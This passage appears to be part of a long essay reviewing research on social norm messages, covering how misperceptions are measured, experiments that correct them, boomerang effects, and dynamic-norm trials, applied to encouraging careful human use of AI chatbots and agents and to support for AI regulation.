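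For a norm message, the useful comparison is the average guess minus the true figure, which shows whether people guess too high or too low. The German teachers probably overestimated their students' AI use, since they expected it to be very frequent. The students overestimated their teachers' use by assuming it was about the same as their own. But the 1.02 does not show how large either overestimate was.

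### Getting more honest figures

The surest remedy is to observe the behavior directly. Middlebury had no logs of its students' AI use, so Contractor and Reyes compared what the students reported with two other studies, one of students' chats with Claude and one of ChatGPT logs that undergraduates at another American university volunteered. Explaining concepts and working on texts were common in all three, which suggests that the Middlebury students had not badly misreported what they used AI for. The comparison does not show whether they accurately reported how much they used it. The Claude study counted conversations rather than students, so a student with a hundred chats had as much weight as a hundred students with one chat each. Students who volunteer their logs may also be those with the least to hide.

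Logs are most useful when the behavior happens inside the product. The maker of an AI agent can count how many users leave auto-approve off. But a chatbot's maker cannot see a nurse look up a dose in the hospital's reference book after reading the chatbot's answer, so logs would make checking seem rarer than it is. For behavior like this, researchers could watch a small sample of people at work and compare what they do with their survey answers.

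Where researchers cannot observe a behavior directly, they can ask about it in a way that protects respondents. In one technique, each person privately tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. No single yes shows whether that person has engaged in the behavior, but researchers can calculate the share of people who have. If 65% of the answers are yes, then 50 points come from heads. The other 15 come from the half of respondents who answered truthfully, so 15 out of 50, or 30%, have engaged in the behavior. Imas cautioned that this works when people fear punishment but less well when they do not want to admit something to themselves.

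In an interview for the University of California, Kapoor (2026) discussed a survey that asked more than 95,000 students indirectly about cheating with AI. It found less cheating than some earlier reports. The researcher behind it called the numbers conservative, partly because students had to recognize that they had broken the rules, and the answers were already two years old. Asking indirectly does not reveal cheating that students don't recognize as cheating.

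*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews how self-flattering answers distort research. It concludes that common remedies sometimes fail because they confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive than it was. For example, an elaborate procedure with coins might persuade office workers that skipping a check is a serious offense.

Asking students about their friends, as the Chicago survey did, is an old indirect way to measure behavior, based on the theory that people describe others more frankly than themselves. But if the answers about friends reveal the true rate, they cannot also be evidence that students misjudge it. A researcher who wants a norm message to correct a mistaken belief needs a measure of behavior that does not come from students' guesses about others.

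Paying people for accurate guesses helps researchers measure what they believe about others. People with no stake may answer carelessly or use the question to express an opinion about a group, such as the young. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, offered Americans a $1 bonus if their guess on a randomly chosen question came within three points of the truth. They also asked how many people out of 100 had *said* they try to fight global warming. Respondents who suspected others of exaggerating could allow for it, so their guesses referred to the same thing as the survey figure.

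Payment makes people try harder, but it cannot give them information they lack. The German teachers and students could also earn money for accuracy, but still made large errors. Albers and colleagues had expected the teachers to do better because they see hundreds of students, but found no evidence that they did.

Another approach is to have people guess what others did when a choice required giving something up. In a follow-up study, Andre and colleagues asked people to guess how much of $450 earlier participants had given to a climate charity. Because real money was at stake, the earlier participants had less room to flatter themselves. The average guess was $128, the true average was $225, and 86% of people guessed too low. A study of AI safety could similarly observe how many users accept a slower agent that asks permission, then have other users guess the number.

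A campaign with little money could use a language model to get a first estimate of what people think others do. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to estimate how willing people in 125 countries think others are to pay to fight climate change. The best, a small Claude model, was off by about 5 percentage points on average, roughly as accurate as a statistical model fitted to the survey data. It did best when the researchers also told it how many people in the country were willing to pay, and worse for poorer countries with less internet access. Beliefs about AI habits lack the long record of surveys that climate opinion has, so a model's guess might help decide where to run a survey, but it shouldn't replace one.

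### What corrections change

The best evidence that correcting mistaken beliefs can change behavior comes from Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. Each man privately stated whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room agreed that they should. About 87% agreed, and nearly three-quarters of the men guessed too low. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session.

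Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who had heard the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The researchers phoned the men three to five months later. In the informed group, 16% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the uninformed group, and 6% said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The difference in employment was only about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

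These effects are far larger than those of most norm messages, and the circumstances help explain why. Most of the men already favored women working but held back for fear of what other men would think. The figure concerned men from their own area, some of whom they knew, and they had a single choice to make minutes later. Few AI habits meet these conditions. F-Secure found, for instance, that people who don't check a chatbot's answers most often cite the lack of a reliable source. The closest parallel might be a junior lawyer who wants to tell a partner that an AI draft needs another day of checking but wrongly thinks the other juniors would consider it fussy.

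Andre and colleagues tested whether correcting mistaken beliefs works on a much larger and more ordinary group of people. They first surveyed 2,000 American adults, of whom 62% said they tried to fight global warming and 79% said that Americans should. On average, respondents guessed 51% and 61%. The researchers then randomly assigned 6,000 new participants to read the 62% figure, the 79% figure, or neither. To hold people's attention, the survey revealed the figure piece by piece, added a chart, and kept the last screen up for at least five seconds. Each participant then divided $450 between themselves and the climate charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out 25 of the decisions.

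The information changed people's beliefs about three times as much as it changed their donations or policy support. Asked how common six specific habits were, such as avoiding flights, informed participants gave answers 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations higher. Donations rose from an average of about $249 by $12 in the group that learned what others do and by $16 in the group that learned what others think people should do. The standard deviation of donations in the first survey was about $147, so these increases were roughly 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations. Stated support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax, rose by 0.09 standard deviations after the message about what others do.

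Most of the increase came from people who had guessed too low, as one would expect if correcting their guesses caused it. They gave $15 or $19 more, depending on the message. People who had guessed correctly or too high gave about $5 more, which could easily be chance, so there was no sign that the news discouraged them. The 62% message also had a larger effect on people who doubted that humans cause climate change, who gave $39 more. Andre and colleagues' analysis of these skeptics was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a campaign on it.

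An effect of 0.08 or more would be excellent for a norm message, but the setting was favorable because participants had just read an explanation of the charity's work, the researchers had given them the money, and they made their decision right after the message. The study could not show whether anyone flew less the following year. The published 62% was the share who said they try to fight global warming, which could mean anything from recycling to selling a car.

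*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) reports that, in six surveys in the United States and China, the public, political elites and intellectual elites all underestimated how many people held pro-climate views. In the paper's experiments, people's support for climate policies increased after they updated their beliefs about others. The study measured opinions stated in surveys, so it doesn't show whether anyone voted or volunteered differently.

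Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on correcting climate misperceptions as mixed, with the best results where the gap between perception and reality is large. Across 125 countries, people underestimate others' willingness to contribute 1% of their income by an average of 28.7 percentage points. The 2.5-point gap at Middlebury left almost nothing to correct.

### Public support for regulating AI

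Beliefs about public support for AI rules look like a good candidate for correction, because American polls find broad support. In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, Gallup found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In a Pew report the same year, 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. In 2026, the Annenberg survey found more than twice as much opposition as support for new data centers nearby, although people can oppose a data center for reasons that have little to do with AI safety.

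Much less is known about how widespread people think that support is. The surveys at Chicago, Middlebury and the German universities covered the use of AI, and the 2026 journal study covered favorable attitudes. None measured what share of the population people think wants regulation, and there seems to be no published poll on that question. Without one, nobody can tell whether a message that "80% of Americans want AI safety rules" would surprise readers.

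There are reasons to expect people to underestimate public support for AI rules. Companies and investors who oppose regulation are prominent in the news, and *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes how people's beliefs about what others think tend to lag behind changes in private opinion. The climate surveys found large underestimates of support for action. But Andre and colleagues also found that Americans were accurate or slightly too optimistic about how many of their fellow citizens engaged politically on climate change and how many used green electricity. People could also overestimate support for AI rules, in which case a campaign that assumed an underestimate might end up telling them that support was weaker than they had thought.

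A polling company could cheaply test whether people misjudge public support for a specific rule, such as requiring safety tests before the release of a powerful model. It could ask a representative sample whether they favor the rule, then ask a second sample how many out of 100 people said yes, with a small bonus for accuracy. Both questions would need to use the same words, because support can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Gallup got 80% and Pew got 58%, and a person who guesses 58% is not wrong merely because another pollster got 80%.

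If the gap turned out to be large, the climate experiments suggest how much correcting people's beliefs might raise support. A rise of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, and somewhat less where most people already agree. This is an inference from experiments on another subject, which measured opinions minutes after the message. A shift of that size would matter in a close referendum, and much less for a rule that four in five people already support.

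In the second case, politicians may be the more useful audience. Mildenberger and Tingley found that political elites, like the public, underestimated pro-climate opinion, and a legislator who thinks voters are indifferent to AI rules has little reason to spend time on those rules. Researchers could ask legislators and their staff the same two questions, then give a random half the true figure for their own state or district. Comparing how the two groups vote or which bills they sponsor would test the message better than asking how they feel about regulation.

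## Why norm messages backfire and how to prevent it

Publishing a true and surprising figure can still do harm. It reaches people who already do better than the norm it reports, and it can make a bad habit look normal. Readers may also dislike the group it describes or doubt the figure. Each of these may cause a boomerang effect, though the evidence for some of them is much weaker than commonly thought.

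### Careful people drift toward the average

The best-known example is the 2007 experiment by Schultz and colleagues in San Marcos, California, which inspired the home energy reports. The researchers read the electricity meters of 290 households and hung a note on each door with the household's own daily use, the neighborhood average and some tips, such as using fans instead of air conditioning. On a random half of the notes, they also drew a happy face if the household had used less than the average, or a sad face if it had used more. They left a second note a week later. The table gives average use in kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day.

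| Households | Note | Before | One week after first note | Change | Change three weeks after second note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Comparison only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 | −1.03 |
| Above average | Comparison and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| Below average | Comparison only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Below average | Comparison and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 | +0.10 |

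The last column leaves out 41 households that did not stay on the same side of the average. Light users who got only the comparison increased their use, while those who also got a happy face barely changed. Schultz and colleagues concluded that a descriptive norm moves people toward the average from above and below, and that a sign of approval, which is an injunctive norm, keeps those already doing better than average from getting worse.

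The comparison alone cut use by only 0.05 kWh a day across the 143 households that got it, because light users' increases nearly cancelled out heavy users' savings. Households that also got a face saved an average of 0.62 kWh a day, or about 4%.

But every household got a comparison, so nobody knows what would have happened without one. Unusually high or low measurements tend to be closer to the average the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. A family that spent part of the first fortnight on holiday would count as a light user and then return to its normal use, regardless of the note.

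The published averages fit this explanation well. Households started at an average of about 15.1 kWh a day. Among those that got only the comparison, heavy and light users both moved 19% of the way toward that average, as regression to the mean would predict. Heavy and light users who also got a face both used about two-thirds of a kWh a day less than this pattern would predict. So the comparison may have done nothing, and the faces may have saved a little energy among heavy and light users alike.

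The fairest test compares the two groups of light users, because chance alone decided which group got a face as a mark of approval. The gap between them was 0.65 kWh after a week and 0.88 kWh at the later reading. Based on the paper's averages and test statistics, chance alone would produce gaps that large about 15% and 4% of the time, respectively. This moderately supports adding a mark of approval, but gives weaker support to the claim that a comparison without one makes careful people less careful.

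### Why the average may not move

A message that compares people with the average can change their behavior without changing the average. Suppose half the users of an AI agent review 2 of every 10 actions before the agent carries them out, and half review 8. A message tells them all that the average is 5. If everyone then moves 10% of the way toward 5, the lax users go from 2 to 2.3 and the careful users from 8 to 7.7, so the average is still 5.

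If everyone closes the same fraction of the gap between their own behavior and the average, the average doesn't change. The distances of the people above the average add up to the same total as the distances of the people below it, so the rises and falls cancel. In symbols, let *m* be the average number of actions people review, *x* the number a given person reviews, and *k* the fraction of the gap that people close. Each person's reviewing changes by *k*(*m* − *x*). The average of *m* − *x* over everybody is *m* − *m*, or zero, so the average change is zero for any *k* and any mixture of people.

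The average can move only if some people respond more than others. If lax users move 5% of the way to the average, from 2 to 2.15, and careful users move 10% of the way, from 8 to 7.7, the average falls by 0.075 to 4.925. This outcome is plausible when the safe behavior is tedious, because careful people can follow the norm by doing less work, while lax people have to do more. If the percentages were reversed, the average would rise by 0.075.

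Repeating the message makes matters worse. If the company sends the new average every month and users keep responding at the same rates, the average falls to about 4.4 after a year and eventually settles at 4. By then the careful users have dropped by 4 and the lax users have risen by only 2. *The Central Role of Social Dynamics in Nudging Social Norms* (2024) uses its own simple model to argue that a nudge that works once in a small sample may not raise compliance when a whole population receives it repeatedly.

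Schultz and colleagues noted that the total effect of a message depends on how the behavior is distributed, and that a message is more likely to raise the behavior if most people are below the average. That is true if everyone moves the same amount toward the average. In San Marcos, 160 households started below the average and 127 above it, so total electricity use would have risen if each had moved 1 kWh. For agents, the same skew would help. If a few users review nearly everything and most review almost nothing, equal steps toward the average would increase total reviewing.

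Safety can also improve or worsen while the average number of reviews stays the same. If people review the riskiest actions first, a lax user's third review prevents more harm than a careful user's eighth, so moving both groups toward the average would make agent use safer overall. But if the careful users review more because their agents handle hospital records, even a small decline among them could matter more than a larger improvement among people whose agents sort holiday photos.

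### Keeping careful people careful

The simplest way to prevent the drift is to show the message only to people below the average. In the example, if the lax users move 5% and the careful users don't see the message, the average rises by 0.075. An agent's maker could do this because the agent's logs record how often each user looks at an action before approving it, though not how closely.

Targeting also makes better use of money. Knittel and Stolper (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, estimated that a New England energy report program would have had three to five times the net benefits if it had sent reports only to households likely to respond enough to justify the cost. A rule based only on a household's past electricity use did about as well as more complicated ones, so a firm with simple records may also be able to target well. But part of the gain came from mailing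 fewer letters, a saving that hardly matters for on-screen notices.

When everyone has to see the same text, such as on a poster, a sender can add approval of the desired behavior. The evidence for this beyond San Marcos is mixed. In the home energy reports, the smiley-face ratings did not significantly affect whether light users increased their consumption. Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues (2020) found in *The interaction of descriptive and injunctive social norms in promoting energy conservation* that social information saved more energy when descriptive and injunctive norms agreed. When they conflicted, as when light users are praised but also learn that their neighbors use more, behavior depended on which signal was stronger. A small thumbs-up beside a large chart may therefore not be enough to prevent a backfire.

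Wording can remove part of the problem. Stating an average or a lenient threshold gives careful people a lower standard to drift toward. Schultz and colleagues give the example of telling students that most of their peers have "four or fewer drinks" at a party, which makes abstaining look odd. A message that most users review at least three actions in ten would have the same defect. If most users do read every payment before an agent sends it, saying so is safer, because it gives careful users no lower standard to copy. This is an inference from the drinking example, not an experimental result.

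### Advertising the bad behavior

Campaigners often try to get people to act by announcing how widespread a problem is. Signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, for example, warned that visitors were stealing 14 tons of petrified wood a year. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) suspected that visitors mainly learned from such signs that taking wood was normal.

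With a park's permission, researchers laid 20 marked pieces of wood along each of three paths, put a sign at each entrance, and counted the missing pieces two hours later. They rotated four signs among the paths over five weekends, and 2,655 visitors passed through in that time.

| What the sign told visitors | Pieces laid out | Pieces taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 240 | 19 | 7.92% |
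| The vast majority have left the wood | 300 | 15 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 300 | 16 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 300 | 5 | 1.67% |

This study cannot show that the first sign increased theft, though people often cite it as proof, because every path had a sign. The difference between the two signs about past visitors, 7.92% against 5.00%, could also be due to chance. There is better evidence that the plain prohibition worked best, with a theft rate of 1.67% against 5.95% for the other three signs together. But the kind of norm cannot explain why it did better than the polite request to leave the wood, since both were requests. The prohibition also had a picture of a hand taking wood under a red circle and bar. All these rates are based on a total of 55 missing pieces, and the same person may have taken several of them.

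The researchers gave the park their results, but it kept its signs. Visitors had told rangers that hearing how much was stolen would make them less likely to steal. People often misjudge what influences them, so the theft counts deserve more weight than the interviews, but the small number of thefts makes the park's decision more defensible.

Evidence from other settings supports this. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues describe a university program in which young women talked about their own eating disorders, after which participants had more symptoms than before. They also describe a school program in which pupils practiced refusing drinks and came away believing that drinking was more common among their classmates. *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study in the United States, found that people were less likely to wear masks later if few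 people around them wore them. What others did also predicted later mask wearing better than what others approved of, so a line about approval may not always make up for a discouraging figure.

In line with the litter research, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues recommend saying that the bad behavior is rare where that is true, and otherwise saying that people disapprove of it. Fewer than 5% of the park's roughly one million yearly visitors took the 14 tons of wood, so its managers could truthfully have said that almost everyone left the wood alone.

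A campaign could report F-Secure's chatbot survey in two ways. A headline that one user in six has typed sensitive data into a chatbot makes the mistake look ordinary, but the same answers show that more than four in five say they have never done it. People may understate their own lapses, which would affect both figures. A norm message about checking chatbot answers is harder to write, because most users don't check regularly. A campaign would do better to leave that rate out and report that nearly nine in ten accept at least part of the responsibility, or to ask people to check.

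A figure left out of a message to users can still be shared with people who need it to make decisions. A regulator deciding whether agents should have to ask before spending money needs to know how few people review what their agents do, and so does a company choosing a default setting. The figure can backfire when the sender gives it to the people whose behavior it describes, hoping to shame them.

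### Rejecting the group

Norm messages rely on people wanting to be like the group described, but sometimes people want to be unlike it. *Descriptive norms can "backfire" in hyper-polarized contexts* (Rand and Yoeli, 2024) reports a 2022 test of this with American Democrats who preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Some read that 9 out of 10 Trump supporters in an earlier study said they would never wear masks indoors. The researchers then asked all the participants how often they planned to wear a mask over the next month.

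Those who read about Trump supporters planned to wear masks more often than those who read nothing. The effect was d = 0.16 among 1,583 people, and two replications with about 1,000 people each gave 0.18 and 0.22. These effects are respectable for a norm message, but the studies measured intentions, not actual mask wearing.

Rand and Yoeli suggest that people who read that the other side refuses masks infer that their own friends probably disapprove of refusing them. In the third study, 30.6% of participants who read nothing thought that fellow Biden supporters, friends and family would look at least slightly unfavorably on going without a mask, compared with 40.8% of those who read about Trump supporters. This expectation statistically accounted for 44% of the effect on intentions. The analysis cannot prove that the expectation changed people's intentions, since people who had decided to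 wear masks may have then concluded that their friends would want them to.

A fourth study tested cheating, a behavior not associated with either party. Participants flipped a virtual coin and earned 30 cents if they reported heads, but the researchers had fixed the first flip to land on tails. Of the Biden supporters, 13.3% falsely reported heads, compared with 19.6% of those who had read that 9 out of 10 Trump supporters got heads. So Biden supporters copied the other side even though they presumably thought both sides had the same standards about cheating. The equivalent message about Biden supporters did not change what Trump supporters reported.

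The worrying case for a campaign is the reverse, in which people avoid the safe behavior because they hear that a group they dislike has adopted it. Rand and Yoeli did not test that. They cite an earlier experiment by Carey and colleagues that came close, telling people that 56% of Republicans planned to wear masks. That message had no clear effect either way, and did about as well as a message about the reader's own party. One result from the first study also counts against the lesson of the petrified wood. Democrats who read that 9 out of 10 *Biden* supporters would never wear masks lowered their estimates of how many would, but their own intentions did not fall. Rand and Yoeli think the most likely reason is that participants trusted their own experience over the message.

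Schultz and colleagues describe Costa and Kahn's reanalysis of the energy report data, which found that one group of politically conservative households used more electricity after getting the reports. These households already used more than their neighbors, did not give to environmental groups and did not pay extra for renewable power. They presumably saw saving energy as something other people believed in.

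A norm message can backfire when it describes people the audience sees as opponents, even if AI doesn't divide people by political party. A programmer who enjoys letting agents run overnight may see people who sign pledges against AI this way, and a message about how many have signed could reinforce the programmer's view that caution is for the other side. A message about how many experienced programmers limit their agents' access would be less likely to provoke that reaction. Before writing a message, a campaign can find a suitable group by asking its audience whose judgment they respect on the subject.

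### Rejecting the message

People may also reject a figure because they don't believe it. The essay *Eating vegetarian is not like voting* describes an experiment by Dannenberg, Klatt and Weingärtner (2024) in which first-year students at a German university could win a voucher for three sandwiches and had to choose vegan, vegetarian or meat. Some read that 60% of a group of older students ate a vegetarian or vegan diet, some read that only a small minority did, and the rest were given no figure. Half of the students also learned that they would have to announce their choice publicly if they won.

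The figures made little difference overall. Women responded somewhat and men hardly at all, though men who read the 60% figure and expected an audience showed "a slight tendency to choose more meat." That tendency is too weak to count as evidence that men choose meat in protest, although the study often comes up in discussions of that idea. The essay offers a simpler explanation. Surveys put vegetarians at roughly 1% to 4% of Germans, and the students knew from daily life that most people eat meat. Even someone who believed the 60% figure might think the group was strange and not want to join it.

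By comparison, the essay cites an American campaign that raised turnout from 29.7% to 37.8% by telling people it would reveal to their neighbors whether they had voted. Most Americans already think voting is a duty. This suggests that public pressure works when people already share the norm, and that announcing a norm is a poor way to create one. A claim that 60% of office workers check every chatbot answer would probably meet the same disbelief from people who watch their colleagues paste answers into emails all day.

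*A Social Norms Intervention Going Wrong* (Richter, Thøgersen and Klöckner, 2018) shows how easily a norm message can fail. To promote products with a sustainability label, the researchers put fish-shaped signs on seafood freezers in Norwegian and German supermarkets. One sign only explained the label. The other seven added that 4%, 11%, 28%, 52%, 69%, 82% or 91% of the shop's seafood customers had chosen labeled products the day before. The researchers changed the signs from day to day and compared sales before, during and after the two weeks the signs were up.

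None of the eight signs had a significant effect on the share of labeled seafood. Richter and colleagues then analyzed the signs in groups. In Norway, the sign without any figure raised the labeled share, and adding a figure cancelled the gain. In Germany, signs citing shares below 50% reduced the labeled share, and those citing higher shares nearly did. These results are weak evidence that norms backfire, because the researchers chose the groups partly from patterns they had noticed in the data. The signs did, however, increase total sales of the seafood products under study, labeled and unlabeled, by 42%.

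Richter and colleagues suspect that the picture of a fish simply made shoppers think of fish. In their follow-up, 295 Austrians shopped in a virtual supermarket after seeing a picture of seafood, dairy products or a palm tree, and those who saw seafood bought more of it. Most could not remember the words that went with the picture. Some shoppers in the real stores may have read the signs more carefully, and they had reason to doubt them, since a regular customer could have read on Monday that 91% of people chose the label and on Tuesday that 4% did.

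A sender can avoid most of this by using one believable figure from a group the reader can picture, and keeping it the same until the facts change. If the true figure is so surprising that readers will doubt it, the sender should give its source. On a crowded screen, someone who glances at the message for half a second is more likely to take in a direct instruction than a sentence with a percentage in it. In the Norwegian shops, the only sign that seemed to help had no figure on it.

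### How often large trials find a backfire

Backfire is uncommon in large trials. The best evidence comes from Knittel and Stolper, who analyzed 15 randomized rollouts of energy reports to 902,581 customers of Eversource, New England's largest electric utility. On average, the reports cut electricity use by 9 kWh a month, or about 1%. To find out who responded, Knittel and Stolper used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits households into similar groups and compares those that got the reports with those that did not. Predicted savings ranged from about 1 to about 33 kWh a month, and no type of household increased its use.

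Earlier versions of the same research found some increases. Knittel and Stolper (2020) reported effects ranging from a 30 kWh saving to a 10 kWh increase, with "suggestive evidence" of a boomerang among households that used less than their neighbors, and Knittel and Stolper (2021) wrote that such effects became more common in later years. The 2025 analysis is more reliable, but the change shows that light users respond so little that a different analysis can turn a tiny saving into a tiny increase. Knittel and Stolper also cite Allcott's finding that the tenth of households with the lowest use did not measurably change their use, while the highest tenth cut theirs by 6.3%.

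Byrne and colleagues (2018), however, found that energy reports increased consumption among light users and among households that had overestimated how much they used compared with others. Such households learn that they compare better than they expected, which a sender can anticipate by measuring beliefs first.

The forest's predictions are averages for similar households, so they could miss individual households that started using more energy. The tips and the prospect of a lower bill could also hide a drift toward the average, since they encourage both light and heavy users to use less. A message that tells AI users only the average is closer to the plain door notes in San Marcos, where the net saving was about a third of one percent.

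## Using a trend when the safe behavior is still uncommon

When few people do the safe thing, as with checking a chatbot's answers, an honest static norm works against the sender. Stanford political economist Neil Malhotra said in an article for the university's business school (Simmons, 2020) that senders who don't want to deceive people can use static norms only where most people already do what the message encourages.

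When a safe behavior is still uncommon, a message can use a dynamic norm, which describes how the behavior is spreading. Suppose 20% of a firm's staff checked AI answers last year and 30% do now. Telling staff that three in ten of them check can discourage checking, but it is just as true that more of them check than last year, and hearing that may encourage it. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on eating less meat, and later trials have given it much weaker support than the early ones.

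### The café where meatless orders doubled

Gregg Sparkman and Greg Walton, the Stanford psychologists who proposed dynamic norms, needed to study an uncommon behavior. Only about 3% of Americans call themselves vegetarian, according to Simmons. *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (Sparkman and Walton, 2017) reports three online and two field experiments. In one of the online experiments, some participants read that some Americans were trying to eat less meat, and others read that some Americans were changing and now ate less meat. The second group was more interested in eating less meat.

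Stanford News' *Changing behaviors may be easier when people see norms changing* (2017) describes the best-known experiment, in which people waiting in line at a campus café filled in a survey containing one of two statements. The static version was about people who "limit how much meat they eat" and the dynamic version about people who "are starting to limit" it. Among those who read the dynamic version, 34% ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of those who read the static one and 21% of a control group that read neither. The dynamic message therefore doubled orders only relative to the static one. Its gain over the control group was 13 points, which is still very large for a norm message.

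Mentioning change also helped where the norm was already favorable. Both laundry room signs said most residents used full loads. Over three weeks, the number of loads fell by nearly 30% in buildings where the sign also said residents were changing, by 10% in buildings with the static sign, and not at all in buildings without a sign.

Sparkman and Walton think part of the explanation is what they call preconformity, in which people expect a change to continue and adjust early to the norm they see coming. In their experiments, participants who read about the change expected people to eat less meat in the future, and this expectation helped explain their greater interest in cutting back.

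They also think that seeing others change weakens people's reasons for not changing. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they describe experiments from 2019 on three such reasons. Smokers who learned that many others had quit became more confident that they could quit too. People who learned that others were avoiding screens late at night came to think that doing so was more important. Men who read that more men were calling themselves feminists felt they had more in common with feminists.

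Sparkman and Walton then tested whether learning that others are changing affects whichever obstacle a person is thinking about most. Each participant read an article that blamed late-night screen use on either addiction, indifference, or the idea that only weirdos switch off. Those who then learned that many people were changing the habit worried less about the obstacle in their article.

Similar obstacles hinder careful AI use. An accountant may think there is no time to check every figure in an AI-written report, and hearing that other accountants have started checking would suggest that there is time. The effect on accountants is an inference, and the 2019 experiments measured beliefs, intentions and political support, which often change without behavior changing.

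### Trials in restaurants and cafeterias

The café experiment's method is impractical because restaurants can't hand every diner a questionnaire. In four field experiments published in 2020, Sparkman, Malhotra, Walton and two colleagues instead put a short note on menus, saying for example that customers were starting to choose more meatless dishes. According to *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a Regression to the Meat overview by a researcher who studies meat reduction, the first three experiments raised vegetarian orders by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, though not all of these increases were statistically significant. The fourth lowered vegetarian orders by 3.7 points.

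Other researchers then ran larger trials. Çoker, Pechey and colleagues (2022), in *A dynamic social norm messaging intervention to reduce meat consumption*, randomly chose when each of 22 British store restaurants would display a message, and found no effect. Restaurants often displayed the signs inconsistently, so the team designed a more careful trial. Çoker, Pechey and Jebb (2025), in *Testing the effect of a dynamic descriptive social norm message*, randomly assigned workplace cafeterias to show the message or not. For eight weeks, banners, posters and floor stickers told diners that more and more of their colleagues were choosing vegetarian options. Sales of meat-free meals did not rise.

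| Where the message appeared | Change in meat-free share (points) | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| American campus burger café | 0 to +1.7, depending on the analysis | In some analyses |
| Californian lunch delivery website | About +2.5 | No |
| Italian restaurant in California, lunch | +2.2 | Yes |
| Same restaurant, dinner | −3.7 | Yes |
| 22 British store restaurants | 0.0 | No |
| 25 British workplace cafeterias | −2.2 | No |
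| 45 German burger restaurants | About +1 | Yes, but not randomized |

In the workplace cafeterias, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 2.9. The trial therefore cannot rule out the small gains that Sparkman and colleagues found on menus, but it rules out a gain close to the 13 points at the café.

The loss at dinner is harder to explain, because the same restaurant had gained at lunch. Sparkman told Simmons that diners seemed to be insisting on their right to choose, and the loss was largest among parties that ordered the most per person. Malhotra suggested that people see dinner out as a special occasion and are less open to suggestions then. Both explanations came after the result, and the note was on the dinner menu for only 17 days, so the loss may be partly due to chance. Even so, a message about a trend can evidently annoy the people it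 is meant to persuade.

Several studies have also used longer texts. In one, described in *Regression to the Meat*, Americans read opinion pieces about the growing number of people cutting back on meat, then reported eating 7% to 9% less of it for at least five months. That would be a large and unusually lasting effect, but a follow-up with a representative American sample found no change in reported meat eating, according to Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2024) in *Shifting norms, static behaviour*.

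Aldoh and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of dynamic and static norms. They told British adults that 33% of the population had done something to eat less meat in 2020, such as taking smaller portions. Some participants read that this figure had risen every year for five years (the dynamic norm), and others read that it had stayed about the same (the static norm). Some also saw a line graph of the figures, and a control group read nothing about other people. All 1,294 participants then rated their attitude, interest and intentions on scales from 0 to 100.

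Overall, the trend had no advantage. The results were five to six times as likely if it made no difference as if it had the modest benefit the researchers expected. In text alone, the trend did worse, with an average intention to eat less meat of 43.6 among people who read about it, 51.4 among those who read that nothing had changed, and 47.8 in the control group. With the graph, the averages were 51.4 for the trend and 47.9 for the flat line, a difference that could be chance. A week later, people who had read about the trend reported no greater cut in meat eating than the others.

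Aldoh and colleagues suggest that a graph makes a change easier to grasp, since many people struggle with percentages. Their participants may also have already known about the trend. In an earlier study by the same researchers, more than 80% of participants expected meat eating to decline.

### Which wordings did better

The studies that *Unpacking dynamic norms* pooled, all on environmental behavior, showed correlations of 0.03 to 0.10 between dynamic norm messages and the results. In terms of Cohen's d, that is roughly 0.06 to 0.20. The size of the effect depended partly on how the researchers had worded the message:

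- Messages about people did better than messages about the behavior alone. "Customers are starting to choose meatless dishes" has people in it, whereas "our meatless burgers are on the rise," which the campus burger café put on its menu board, does not.
- Messages about a change over a short period did better than messages about a change over a long one.
- Messages that people are giving up a harmful behavior did better than messages that they are taking up a good one.
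- Messages that added approval to the trend did better than messages that only described what people do.

For AI, these findings suggest using a sentence such as "Since spring, fewer of us paste client data into chatbots, and most of us think that's right," provided that both halves are true. But most of the comparisons are between studies that also differed in behavior, country and participants, and those differences may explain some of a wording's success.

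Most surprisingly, messages about a general group, such as a country's population, did better than messages about a specific one, although the common advice is to use a specific group. *Can social norms promote sustainable food consumption?* (Pollicino, Zamzow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, found limited success, and recommended finding reference groups to suit particular segments of the population. Sparkman told Simmons that people respond more to others who seem similar to them. At the campus burger café, the extra vegetarian orders came mainly from customers paying with a university ID, who had more in common with the café's regulars than tourists did.

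The cafeteria messages may have had no effect because they named the diners' own employer. A change across a whole country may look more likely to last than a change in one office. Readers can also check a claim about people they see every day, and diners who eat with the same colleagues may have noticed no change. Until a single large trial compares general and specific groups, a sender should test both and not assume that the closer group will work better.

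### What a trend message needs

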